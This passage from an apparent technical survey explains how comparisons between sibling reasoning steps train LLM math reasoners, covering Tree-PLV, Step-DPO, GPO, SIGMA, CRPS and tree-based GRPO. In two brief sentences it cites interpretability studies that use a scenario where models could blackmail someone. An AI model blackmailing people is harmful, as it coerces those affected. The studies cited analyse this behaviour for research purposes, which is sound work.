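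Only the first term of the sum compares siblings. After step d, the two solutions have different prefixes, and the loss favours every step of the successful solution over the corresponding step of the failed one. These later terms are closer to outcome supervision. Tree-PLV also ranks finished solutions using only the score at the end. Its results are therefore evidence for a mixture of step and outcome feedback.

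He and colleagues trained the scorer on about 100,000 pairs from 6,000 GSM8K problems. They then used it to choose one of 64 solutions to each test problem. The table shows how often the chosen answer was right for each of the three models that wrote the solutions, from weakest to strongest.

| How the solution was chosen | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, tuned on MetaMATH | WizardMath-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
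| Majority vote | 67.6% | 83.6% | 88.9% |
| ORM | 70.7% | 85.7% | 84.3% |
| Self-Explore | 72.2% | 86.1% | 88.9% |
| *Math-Shepherd* | 74.9% | 87.1% | 89.2% |
| Tree-PLV | 82.8% | 87.7% | 90.1% |

Tree-PLV's lead over *Math-Shepherd* shrinks from 7.9 points with the weakest model to 1.0 point, or about 13 of the 1,319 test problems, with the strongest. The lead also shrank on 500 competition problems from MATH, which the scorer hadn't trained on, from 5.6 points with Mistral-7B to 0.4 points, or two problems, with WizardMath-7B. This is partly because a stronger model produces fewer wrong answers to avoid. These are all small models from 2023 and 2024, so the large gain with Mistral-7B doesn't reliably predict how much the method would help a current model.

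The comparison with Self-Explore suggests that a shared prefix isn't enough. Self-Explore finds the first wrong step in a solution and samples a correct continuation from just before it, so its pairs also share a prefix. With Mistral-7B, it scored 10.6 points lower than Tree-PLV. He et al. note that Self-Explore needs wrong solutions to form pairs, so it has trouble with problems the model usually solves, whereas a tree can supply many pairs for one problem.

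The researchers also trained scorers on different kinds of feedback. Scorers trained on preferences between whole solutions, steps or tokens all did better than one trained on right-or-wrong labels for whole solutions, and step preferences worked best. Some of Tree-PLV's gain therefore comes from learning to rank, which is what choosing among 64 solutions requires, rather than from comparing sibling steps.

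In another test, the scorer improved as the margin increased, then got worse when the margin reached 0.5. A wider margin removes more of the pairs that are in the wrong order by chance, but it also removes close comparisons, which the scorer needs in order to learn finer distinctions. He and colleagues tested Tree-PLV only on finished solutions, so these results don't show whether it can guide a search or serve as a reward.

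### Useful steps and valid steps

Comparing siblings by their rollouts shows which step is more useful for reaching the answer, but not which one is valid. In one of He and colleagues' training pairs, for example, the task is to work out how much money a bakery makes if it bakes 12 pies an hour, cuts each into 3 pieces, sells each piece for $4 and spends $0.50 making each pie. Both solutions begin by calculating that there are 36 pieces. The preferred one then multiplies 36 by $4 to get $144 and subtracts the $6 cost to reach $138. The rejected one first notes that the bakery can make 36 pieces in an hour, which is true but adds nothing. Its next line confuses the price of a piece with the cost of a pie, and the solution ends at $18.

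The two solutions first differ where one makes the true statement and the other multiplies, so training lowers the statement's score relative to the multiplication. This is reasonable if the aim is to find steps that lead to right answers. A person checking whether each step is valid would accept both and mark the error one line later.

Ranking steps by value can also put a false step above a valid one. The false equation "5x = 6x + 14" has a value of 0.4 for a model that often makes sign errors. A valid but awkward step from which the same model reaches the correct answer only 20% of the time would rank below it. More rollouts would only make this ranking more certain, because the false step's true value is higher.

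An essential step can also have an advantage near zero if the model would have written it anyway. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 long solutions to 10 difficult problems. For each sentence, they ran 100 rollouts that kept it and 100 that replaced it, and measured how much the distribution of final answers changed. Sentences that made a plan or went back over earlier work had larger effects than calculations. When they instead made the model answer immediately after each sentence, calculations had the largest effect. The plan often determines which calculation comes next, so if a calculation is replaced, the model usually does the same calculation later. Comparing alternatives is therefore better at identifying steps where the model made a choice than steps that were necessary.

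The small gap between A and C has the same cause. A model that writes "so x is even" will usually expand the bracket on the next line, so the comparison measures the effect of delaying the expansion, not of leaving it out. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that models often write a removed idea again later. The researchers therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text. In a test scenario where models could blackmail someone, planning sentences stood out once ideas were removed completely, whereas every type of sentence had shown a similar effect under simple replacement.

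A model can also compare siblings in words, looking for errors and gaps as well as counting successes. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, compare each step of a solution with up to two siblings, criticise the step and rewrite it. They then fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B on 15,000 of the rewritten solutions. It averaged 46.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 33.6% after training on the original solutions. But it reached 45.5% after training on solutions that GPT-4o-mini wrote itself, so most of the 13-point gain may come from GPT-4o-mini's ability and not from comparing siblings.

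*Branch2Skill* (2026) compares alternative actions that follow the same history to improve written instructions for an AI agent. If one action fails and another succeeds, the difference can show that the instructions left out a necessary earlier action.

### Who finishes the solution

Step values depend on the model that writes the rollouts, as *SCAN* (2025) also points out, so the differences in value between sibling steps depend on it too. Comparing siblings removes the effect of the difficulty they share, but not the effect of the model's particular strengths and weaknesses. If a model handles fractions badly, a step that leads to fractions will get a lower value than one that avoids them, even if both are sound.

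Setlur and colleagues call the model that writes the rollouts the prover, and it doesn't have to be the model that wrote the steps. You can get a stronger prover by letting a model make K attempts and counting a success if any of them is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability Q, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ. The next table applies this formula to two pairs of siblings.

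| Attempts per rollout | Gap between steps worth 0.90 and 0.10 | Gap between steps worth 0.10 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The best prover depends on the steps being compared. A very strong prover solves the easier problem from almost any step, even after the mistake in step B, so the gap between the steps nearly disappears. On the harder problem, a weak prover fails from almost any step, and giving it extra attempts makes the difference between steps visible.

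The researchers' experiments fit this pattern. In beam search with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, a prover with 4 attempts gave better results than one with 2 or 32. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than with itself. The researchers also warn against a prover that ranks steps very differently from the model that uses them, because a step that only the prover can build on doesn't help that model.

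### Siblings that teach nothing

Models often produce sibling steps with nearly the same meaning. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, measured this on GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They converted continuations from the same prefix into vectors that represent their meaning and calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. Most pairs scored above 0.95. More similar continuations tended to lead to fewer distinct answers, with an average correlation of about −0.5.

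The method keeps and expands fewer steps when the alternative steps are similar. In one test with Qwen3-32B on competition problems, it used about 90% fewer tokens without losing accuracy. With the Llama model and beam search on GSM8K, it used 17% fewer tokens, and accuracy fell by about a point.

However, similar wording doesn't always mean similar value. Steps A and B differ only in their last number (14 or 7), so a similarity measure might treat them as duplicates, although they are the most informative pair in the example. The correlation of −0.5 is also consistent with many continuations that look alike but end differently.

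Where branches start also affects how much they differ. In *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026), branches that started at the end of a step had an average similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.89 for branches that started at random positions within a step. Partway through a step, the words already written leave little room for a different idea.

Siblings with different content still give no training signal if all their rollouts succeed or all fail. Suppose a problem is so hard that each rollout from three siblings has a 2% chance of success. With eight rollouts per sibling, all 24 will fail about 62% of the time. At the other extreme, a model may already be certain to reach the answer from any reasonable next step, so all the rollouts succeed.

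Few points in a long solution may be worth comparing. For one solution to an AIME problem, *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) used 16 rollouts to estimate the value at each of 128 line breaks. The value changed by at least 0.25 at only eight of them, and some of these changes may be noise because there were so few rollouts. One common method is to branch where the model's prediction of the next word is uncertain. This method placed six of its ten branches in a part of the solution where every rollout already succeeded. Uncertainty about the next word often means only that there are several ways to say the same thing.

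The researchers instead asked the model for its final answer at each candidate point and branched where that answer changed most. In this example, the ten branches they chose covered 3.6 times as much change in value.

### When every sibling is wrong

The shared prefix cancels out of the comparison even when it contains a mistake. If the model has already mistakenly written the denominator as 7 − 3x, comparing the next steps can show which one gives the best chance of recovery, but not that the prefix is wrong. One step will usually rank first, even if its value is 0.05 and the others have values of 0.01. A training method that uses only the ranking can't distinguish this case from one where the best step is excellent.

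Siblings from one model may also all contain the same error. If the model always misreads "7 less than 3 times its numerator" as 7 − 3x, every first step it samples will include that mistake, and the correct reading will never appear in a comparison. *DeepSearch* (2025) argues that ordinary sampling quickly settles into a few likely patterns and rarely produces the solutions that would correct a model's systematic errors. Sampling more siblings helps only if the model sometimes writes the correct alternative.

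A person or another model could supply an alternative step, but the original model may not make good use of a step it wouldn't have written. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into reasoning about blackmail. Handwritten sentences had no effect on the text that followed in 24.5% of cases, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had produced itself at that point. If an inserted step has no effect on the text that follows, the rollouts are weak evidence of how good the step was.

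In the first phase of collecting PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had labellers judge several candidates for each next step. Labellers who marked every candidate negative could write their own step. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen positive step, or from a neutral one if none were positive. Unlike rollouts, these labels compared candidates using people's judgements of correctness and progress.

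The process was slow. At many steps, the alternatives were repetitive, and labellers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. Some solutions kept making reasonable statements with hardly any progress, while others needed constant correction. About 85% of the solutions ended correctly, which is unsurprising because labellers kept steering them back to good steps. The researchers collected about 40,000 labels this way, then switched to having labellers read one complete solution at a time.

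## How are comparisons between alternative steps turned into training data?

Researchers turn comparisons between alternative steps into training data in two main ways. They can mark one step as better than another and train the model to prefer it. They can also have a language model describe the differences in words and write an improved solution, then train the model to imitate that solution.

### The loss for a pair of next steps

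Direct preference optimization (DPO) originally compared two complete answers to the same prompt. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, apply it to two possible next steps after the same prefix. If s is the prefix, a⁺ the better step and a⁻ the worse one, the loss is:

L = −log σ( β log[π(a⁺|s) / π_ref(a⁺|s)] − β log[π(a⁻|s) / π_ref(a⁻|s)] )

- π(a|s) is the probability that the model in training writes step a after prefix s.
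- π_ref(a|s) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before training.
- β is a constant. A larger β keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.
- σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1, as in Tree-PLV's ranking loss.

For the three siblings that follow "5x = 2(3x − 7)", the model initially writes A (5x = 6x − 14) 60% of the time, B (5x = 6x − 7) 20% and C (so x is even) 20%. Before training, both ratios for the pair A–B are 1, so the loss is 0.69. If training raises A to 75% and lowers B to 5%, the loss with β = 0.5 falls to 0.37.

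### Why the two steps need the same prefix

The loss comes from a reinforcement learning problem. Suppose each step earns a reward r(s, a), and we want the policy with the highest average reward after a penalty for moving away from the frozen copy. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy is:

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) × exp(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

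Z(s) is the normalising term that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the sum of π_ref(a|s) × exp(r(s, a)/β) over every step the model could write, which is far too many to calculate. Rearranging the formula gives the reward:

r(s, a) = β log[π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)] + β log Z(s)

Z depends on the prefix but not on the step, so subtracting the reward of a⁻ from the reward of a⁺ removes the β log Z term and leaves the expression inside σ in the DPO loss. If the two steps followed different prefixes, s₁ and s₂, the difference would also contain β log Z(s₁) − β log Z(s₂), which is usually not zero.

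The fraction problem has only three sibling steps, so we can check this by hand. If the rewards are the earlier step values (0.90 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.70 for C) and β is 0.5, then Z is 4.69. The best policy writes A 77% of the time, B 5% and C 17%. The scaled log-ratio, β log[π*/π_ref], is +0.13 for A and −0.67 for B. Z cancels when we subtract them, so the difference is 0.80, the same as the difference between their values.

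The normalising term cancels in ordinary DPO too, because two complete solutions to the same problem share that problem as a prefix. But this derivation doesn't allow us to pair the third line of one solution with the third line of another that began differently.

### What whole-solution pairs do to correct steps

The log-probability of a solution is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) show in *Full-Step-DPO* that the resulting update raises the probability of every step in the preferred solution and lowers it for every step in the rejected one, all with the same weight. Lai and colleagues argue that this adds a lot of noise in mathematics, because most failed solutions begin correctly and go wrong partway through.

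Suppose the rejected solution to the fraction problem includes step B. The preferred solution uses a different method, writing the numerator as 2k and the denominator as 5k. This gives 5k = 6k − 7, so k = 7 and the numerator is 14. Training on this pair makes the mistake in the rejected solution less likely, but it also makes that solution's correct opening lines less likely, including "the denominator is 3x − 7".

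If two whole solutions begin with identical text, training on the pair doesn't penalise the correct opening, because the shared lines contribute equally to both solutions and cancel. It still penalises everything after the mistake, including the line "x = 7", which follows correctly from the false equation. Training on a single-step pair penalises only the false equation.

### Pairing the first mistake with a correction

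Lai and colleagues built about 10,000 pairs in three stages:

1. The model solves problems in numbered steps, and the software keeps the solutions with wrong answers.
2. A person or GPT-4 reads each one until the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected step.
3. The model writes several new continuations from just before the mistake, and these supply a correct next step.

Fewer than 500 training steps on these pairs raised accuracy on MATH by nearly 3% for models with more than 70 billion parameters. The best of these models, based on Qwen2-72B-Instruct, reached 70.8%. The pairs include outside information about where the mistakes are, which ordinary DPO on right and wrong answers lacks, so the gain doesn't come from the form of the loss alone.

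The corrections worked better when the model wrote them itself than when people or GPT-4 wrote them. Lai and colleagues say this is because text from people or GPT-4 is unlike what the model normally writes.

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) finds the mistake with fewer resources by using a *Math-Shepherd* PRM to label the steps when it applies Step-DPO. The pairs then inherit the errors of rollout labels, which can mark step B as correct. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes Step-Controlled DPO, which instead generates errors that begin at a chosen step. According to Liu, Xu and colleagues, CausalFlow changes an AI agent's individual actions to find the ones that caused a failure, then pairs each with a correction it has validated.

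Xu and colleagues object that training on the first mistake ignores every other step. They also point out that Step-DPO still uses the ordinary DPO loss, so it is mainly a way of building data. Their alternative keeps whole solutions but gives each step its own weight. In a rejected solution, the weight of step i is:

αᵢ = exp(−γrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−γrⱼ)

Here rᵢ is a PRM's score for the step, and γ controls how strongly the weights depend on the scores. The formula for a preferred solution has no minus signs, so the highest-scoring steps get the most weight. Setting γ to zero makes all the weights equal, as in ordinary DPO.

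Suppose the PRM gives the five lines of the solution through step B the scores 0.63, 0.75, 0.75, 0.13 and 0. With γ = 5, the last two lines get 94% of the weight, which leaves only 6% for the correct opening. But the final line, "x = 7", gets 62% and the mistake itself only 32%, because the final line has the lowest score.

Xu and colleagues trained their PRM without judging steps individually. They sampled 32 solutions to each problem and labelled every step by whether its solution's final answer was right, as Uesato and colleagues did for their ORM. They report that the method beat DPO and Step-DPO on four base models.

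### Taking pairs from a search tree

A search tree supplies sibling steps without anyone having to look for a mistake. The usual method is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds the tree over many passes. On each pass, the software follows a route down from the problem, adds new steps and updates the average result of every step on the route. At each branching point, it follows the sibling with the highest score:

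score = V + c × √(ln N / n)

V is the sibling's average result so far, n is the number of times the search has visited that sibling, N is the number of times it has visited the prefix, and c is a constant. The second term favours steps that the search has rarely tried. Suppose the search has visited the prefix ten times. Step A succeeded on five of its six visits and step B failed on its only one. With c = 1.4, A scores 1.70 and B scores 2.12, so the search tries B again.

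In *Monte Carlo Tree Search Boosts Reasoning via Iterative Preference Learning*, Xie, Goyal and colleagues (2024) pair high-value steps with low-value steps from a search tree. Liu, Xu and colleagues note that these values draw on the model's evaluation of its own steps. This makes the data easy to produce, but a model that always misreads a phrase will probably rate steps based on that misreading highly. Step-level Value Preference Optimization (SVPO), also from 2024, takes its preferences from a search tree too, and trains a separate value model that can help choose steps when the main model is in use.

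*Chain of Preference Optimization* (2024) builds training pairs from the branches that a search discards. At each point on the chosen path, it pairs the chosen step with each alternative that the search rejected, and labels the chosen step as preferred. One search produces many pairs, but a rejected step isn't always a bad one. The two steps often mean nearly the same thing, and training on such a pair steers the model toward one wording over another.

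*TPO* (2024) ranks several branches at once instead of splitting them into pairs. It also adjusts each step's reward according to how closely two steps are related, so the model learns more from steps that clearly differ. The next table shows the training data these methods might take from the fraction problem.

| Method | Preference | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | A over B | A person or GPT-4 finds the first mistake |
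| High and low values in a tree | A over B | Search results and the model's own evaluation |
| *Chain of Preference Optimization* | A over B, A over C | The search kept A and discarded the others |
| *TPO* | A over C over B | A ranking of all the branches |

*CPL* (2024) compares the two approaches. Pairs built around the first mistake may be more accurate, but they cover too few of the ways a solution could go. A tree covers more, but its values are noisier, and the gap in value between the two steps is much larger in some pairs than in others.

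### Branching at the most consequential step

*GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Guided Pivotal Optimization, a method for finding the step that most changed the chance of success. To prepare preference pairs, the method divides a solution into at most 15 steps, runs four rollouts from each, and selects the step with the highest advantage. It then keeps the solution up to and including that step and pairs a continuation that succeeds with one that fails.

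They also prove a theorem about step-level DPO. Suppose the frozen model writes both steps of every pair, and their advantages determine which one is better. The policy that minimises the loss is then:

π(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) × exp(A(s, a)/β)

Imitating the frozen model's own steps, with each step weighted by exp(A/β), where A is the step's advantage, gives the same policy. In the fraction problem, the advantages of steps A, B and C are +0.20, −0.60 and 0, so with β = 0.5 their weights are 1.49, 0.30 and 1. Multiplying these weights by how often the frozen model writes each step, then rescaling, gives 77%, 5% and 17%, the same probabilities we got from the values. They match because subtracting the prefix's value from every reward changes Z but not the policy.

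The theorem describes GPO only loosely. It covers pairs of single steps, while GPO pairs whole continuations that both contain the critical step. The proof also assumes that preferences are partly random, so that the better step is preferred with probability σ(r(a⁺) − r(a⁻)). For A and B, whose values differ by 0.80, the better step would be preferred only 69% of the time.

If the data always mark the higher-value step as better, the DPO loss keeps falling as the worse step's probability approaches zero, whether the two steps differ in value by 0.80 or 0.01. *CPL* adds advantage estimates to the loss so that it also depends on the size of that difference.

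Yu and colleagues tested GPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs:

| Test | Before training | DPO | DPO with GPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 71.6% | 82.4% | 86.8% |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 86.1% | 88.5% |
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions in many subjects | 38.8% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, mixed reasoning tasks | 60.0% | 63.2% | 64.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |

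Both versions started from the same model and used the same training settings, but preparing the data for GPO took about 1.8 times as long. The table doesn't show whether ordinary DPO would match GPO with the same computing budget. The AIME gain is two problems out of 30.

A better-controlled test branched at a random step instead. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, random branching scored 79.9% on MATH-500, almost the same as PPO without branching (79.6%). Branching at the selected step scored about 88%, which is good evidence that the choice of step matters. This is a little surprising because four rollouts per step give a noisy estimate of a change in value, with a standard error that can be as high as 0.35. Results improved with more rollouts, up to about 12 per step.

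The starting scores are oddly low. DeepSeek reported 92.8% on MATH-500 for the same model, higher than any score Yu and colleagues reached after training. A length limit may be one reason. Yu and colleagues limited training sequences to 4,096 tokens, and this model often writes much longer solutions. If their tests had a similar limit, part of the gain could come from the model learning to finish within it.

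Yu and colleagues also asked 50 students to pick the most critical step in each of five failed solutions, from GPO's choice and three random steps. Between 44% and 88% agreed with GPO's choice, compared with the 25% expected by chance. But the students were asked which step mattered most to the failure, while GPO is designed to pick the step that most improved the chance of success. In one problem, GPO had chosen the mistaken step, in which the model counts a stove as the fifth object after a microwave, a lamp and four cars. The students may therefore have been spotting mistakes rather than recognising steps with a high advantage.

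*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* concludes that step-aware preferences make reasoning more faithful and easier to interpret. The main results for Step-DPO and GPO don't test this claim, because they measure answer accuracy.

### When the loss falls but the good step doesn't become likelier

The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the two steps relative to each other, so it can fall even if the better step becomes less likely, as long as the worse step's probability shrinks faster. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that DPO tends to lower the probability of rejected outputs faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones.

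The next table compares two possible results of training on the pair A–B, with β = 0.5 as before. The last column gives the chance of reaching 14, calculated from the step values.

| | A | B | C | Loss | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.69 | 70% |
| First result | 75% | 5% | 20% | 0.37 | 82% |
| Second result | 50% | 2% | 48% | 0.30 | 79% |

The second result has a lower loss but a worse chance of success, because probability moved from A and B to the idle step C. The pair A–B contains no information about C. Adding the pair A–C would help here, but a real model can write far more steps than any dataset can include.

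The survey's other criticism is that DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so it can't discover good steps outside them. The pairs also become less relevant as the model changes. Once the model rarely writes B, another comparison between A and B teaches it very little, and any new mistakes it makes aren't in the data.

### Comparing siblings in words

A preference pair shows that A is better than B, but it doesn't explain why. In *SIGMA*, Ren and colleagues have a language model write the explanation and then use it to improve the solution:

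1. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model builds a search tree for each problem, with three candidates at each point and at most 16 levels.
2. The software extracts the path with the highest total value.
3. For each step on the path, it collects up to two siblings that continue from the same prefix.
4. GPT-4o-mini compares the chosen step with these siblings and writes a critique.
5. In a separate request, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the step using the critique.

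The software works through the path one step at a time. Ren and colleagues call the critique a "textual gradient", by analogy with the numerical gradients that train neural networks, although the procedure doesn't calculate one. The final model learns by ordinary imitation of the rewritten solutions, so it is not trained on the rejected siblings.

To see how much the refinement adds, they trained three base models on 15,000 examples from each of three sources. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

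| Base model | Unrefined search paths | GPT-4o-mini's own solutions | SIGMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 33.6% | 45.5% | 46.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 33.5% | 36.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.0% | 29.0% | 31.6% |

The three datasets cover the same problems and are the same size, but SIGMA's takes more work to produce. It requires a search tree and two requests for every step, while GPT-4o-mini's own solutions require only one request per problem.

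For the other two models, as for DeepSeekMath-7B, GPT-4o-mini's own solutions match most of SIGMA's gain over the search paths. The remaining 1.4 to 2.6 points could come from the siblings, from having a draft to improve, or from the extra round of criticism. Ren and colleagues didn't test a version in which GPT-4o-mini criticises and rewrites the same path without seeing the siblings, which would be needed to separate these explanations.

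Their worked examples also raise doubts about how much the comparisons contribute. In one problem, a triangle with angles of 30°, 60° and 90° has an altitude of 3 to the hypotenuse. The critique approves a sibling step that gives the hypotenuse as 2√3, but the correct length is 4√3. The rewritten solution still reaches 4√3 and the correct area, 6√3, so GPT-4o-mini seems to have solved this problem despite the comparison.

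Rewriting can also produce wrong solutions. One problem defines P as the product of all primes up to 61 and asks how many of the numbers P + 2, P + 3, …, P + 59 are prime. The answer is zero, because every n from 2 to 59 has a prime factor that also divides P and therefore divides P + n. For example, P + 4 is even. The rewritten solution applies this reasoning only when n itself is prime, then cites a "known result" and counts 16 primes.

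It is the only wrong answer among the 11 finished solutions listed in the appendix. Ren and colleagues present it as a refined example. Checking final answers would have caught the error, but their procedure doesn't include that step.

### Comparing successful and failed solutions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Contrasts*, ran a version of the missing test that compared whole solutions instead of sibling steps. Their method, Contrastive Reasoning Path Synthesis (CRPS), also starts with a search tree, built by a Qwen mathematics model. CRPS pairs the shortest correct solution with a wrong solution or a longer correct one. GPT-5-mini compares the two solutions' strategies, finds the first step where their reasoning differs, and comments on the key steps. It then uses its comments to write a new solution, which a program discards if the final answer is wrong.

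The next table gives the average accuracy of DeepSeekMath-7B on the same six benchmarks, after training on 30,000 examples of each kind.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 50.4% |
| Comments on individual steps only | 49.0% |
| Comments on overall strategy only | 48.7% |
| Full method with a randomly chosen contrast | 48.3% |
| Unedited search solutions | 47.7% |
| Rewriting the correct solution without a contrast | 47.5% |

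Here the same model does the rewriting with and without a contrast, so the 2.9-point difference is evidence that the comparison itself helps. Removing the contrast also lowered the score by 2.5 points on Llama 3 8B and 2.2 on Mistral-7B. Rewriting without the contrast was no better than leaving the search solutions unedited.

A randomly chosen contrast recovered only 0.8 of the 2.9 points, so it matters which solution the writer sees. CRPS favours wrong solutions that the search visited often, treating them as the model's most confident mistakes. Visit counts only partly reflect confidence, because the search also visits steps it has rarely tried, and with ten passes per problem this has a large effect on the counts. The method's lead over a random choice suggests the counts are still useful.

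These results don't show that siblings would work as well or better. The two solutions share only the problem, so GPT-5-mini has to identify where they diverge and which differences matter. With siblings, the software already has the point of divergence, but GPT-5-mini would have less information about what each choice leads to.

CRPS also scores higher than SIGMA, 50.4% to 48.2% with 30,000 examples each, but this isn't a fair comparison of the two ideas because CRPS uses a newer model to write its examples and checks the final answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues say they re-implemented SIGMA on their own search data, but the SIGMA scores they list are identical to those Ren and colleagues published.

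DeepSeekMath-7B scored 47.7% when trained on CRPS's unedited search solutions and 33.6% when trained on SIGMA's. CRPS used twice as many examples and a different version of the Qwen model, and its search rewarded only correct answers. Both search paths that SIGMA's appendix traces in full ended in wrong answers. Much of SIGMA's improvement may therefore have come from repairing wrong solutions that a simple answer check could have removed.

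Training on 30,000 CRPS examples took 10 GPU-hours, while training on 590,000 ordinary search solutions took 192 and gave slightly lower accuracy. Those figures exclude the searches and GPT-5-mini's comments. Liu, Chen and colleagues estimate that the savings in training make up for the work of producing the data once a team has trained two models on it.

Written comparison can sometimes find a trace error. In one CRPS example, the search found the right volume for a wedge cut from a cylinder by assuming that the wedge was half the cylinder. GPT-5-mini identified the assumption as unjustified and wrote a new solution that calculated the volume by integration. But the final filter checks only the answer, so it would also accept a rewritten solution with a new trace error. Liu, Chen and colleagues warn that the model writing the comparison may misdiagnose a mistake, for instance by blaming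 the whole strategy for an arithmetic error.

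## How do comparisons between alternative steps become rewards in reinforcement learning?

In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new solutions during training instead of learning from a fixed set of preference pairs. But ordinary GRPO gives every token in a solution the same credit, including good steps in failed solutions and mistakes in successful ones. Since 2024, researchers have tried to fix this by running several continuations from the same point in a solution and crediting each step according to how those continuations end.

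### Averaging final answers up a tree

Suppose the model writes two openings to the fraction problem and four endings to each. In one opening, the model writes the correct denominator, 3x − 7. In the other, it misreads the question and writes 7 − 3x. A program scores each of the eight solutions 1 if its final answer is 14 and 0 otherwise. Three endings from the correct opening reach 14, and the fourth fails because the model expands the bracket wrongly. Three endings from the misread opening reach 14/11. In the fourth, the model flags that answer as odd, rereads the question and gets 14.

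The value of each opening is the average score of its endings, 0.75 for the correct opening and 0.25 for the misreading. The value of the problem is the average of those two, 0.5. Each node's credit is its value minus the average value of its sibling group. The table compares these credits with GRPO's, leaving out the division by the standard deviation.

| Opening | Ending | Solutions | GRPO credit for every token | Tree credit for the opening | Tree credit for the ending |
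|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x − 7 | Correct algebra | 3 | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 3x − 7 | Wrong expansion | 1 | −0.5 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| 7 − 3x | Rereads the question | 1 | +0.5 | −0.25 | +0.75 |
| 7 − 3x | Carries on to 14/11 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

GRPO penalises the correct opening in the second row and rewards the misreading in the third, while the tree does neither. In every row, the tree's two credits add up to GRPO's number, so the tree only changes how that total is divided between the steps. The training signal differs from step to step even though the answer key is the only supervision and nobody has judged the individual steps.

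GRPO's error here is noise that would average out over enough solutions. The four solutions with the correct opening get an average of +0.25 from GRPO, the same value the tree gives that opening. But GRPO uses small groups of separately written solutions, which seldom begin with the same words, so the credit for a good opening often depends on the result of a single solution.

In tests of *VinePPO*, an earlier rollout-based method, learned value networks were poor at comparing next steps. VinePPO calculates step credit without a tree. It samples complete solutions, runs extra continuations from the steps within them, and credits each step with the change in success rate from before the step to after it. Each step needs a new batch of continuations, so longer solutions require more of them. VinePPO uses these continuations only to estimate values, while tree methods usually train on them as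 well.

*TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses almost exactly the procedure in the example. It samples eight continuations at each of three levels, checks the answers at the bottom, averages the results up the tree and compares the steps that share a parent. A step is a block of up to 384 tokens, so a boundary can fall in the middle of a calculation.

GRPO's usual formula can exaggerate small differences between averaged scores. It divides each value's difference from the siblings' average by their standard deviation, so four siblings with values of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 get credits of −1 and +1, the same as siblings with values of 0, 0, 1 and 1. Yang and colleagues divide by μ(1 − μ) instead, where μ is the siblings' average value. The first group then gets credits of ±0.04, and the second gets ±2. Yang and colleagues also discard any group whose values differ by 0.1 or less.

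With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, the method scored an average of 2.9 points higher than GRPO across four benchmarks, and its solutions were 18% shorter. However, a full tree has 512 endings, while GRPO had eight solutions per problem. The tree could use up to 24 times as many tokens, so the result doesn't show that branching works better than GRPO with the same amount of computation.

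### Branching with a fixed budget

Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* with Tree-GRPO, a method for agents that answer questions by searching a collection of documents. Each node in the tree is one complete step, consisting of a thought, a search and the returned text. The software starts with a few independent attempts, picks random points in each, and has the model generate new continuations from those points. Because a new branch reuses the steps before it, two initial attempts with two branches each give six complete attempts for about as much computation as four separate ones.

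The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without branching, using about the same number of tokens and searches in both cases. The table gives average accuracy on four sets of multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several searches. Multiple scores come from trees of different shapes.

| Budget per question, in complete attempts | Without branching | With branching |
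|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 14.9% | 31.6% |
| About 4 | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| About 8 | 31.4% | 35.1%, 36.4% |
| About 16 | 33.9% | 36.1%, 36.5%, 37.3% |

Branching with a budget of four attempts beat ordinary GRPO with 16. The gain was much smaller on questions that need only one search, because they involve few intermediate decisions to tell apart. On those questions, it was at most two points with budgets of four or more.

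Tree-GRPO compares each attempt with the others in its own tree and with attempts from all the trees for that question, then gives every token in the attempt the sum of the two results. It doesn't average scores up the tree one node at a time, but the comparison within a tree still works at the level of steps because siblings share their early tokens. If one sibling gets +1 and the other −1, the two updates roughly cancel on the shared steps and push the model towards the first sibling's continuation and away from the second's. Ji and colleagues show that, with right-or-wrong outcomes, this update has the same form as step-level DPO with a different weight, except that the model produces new pairs as it trains.

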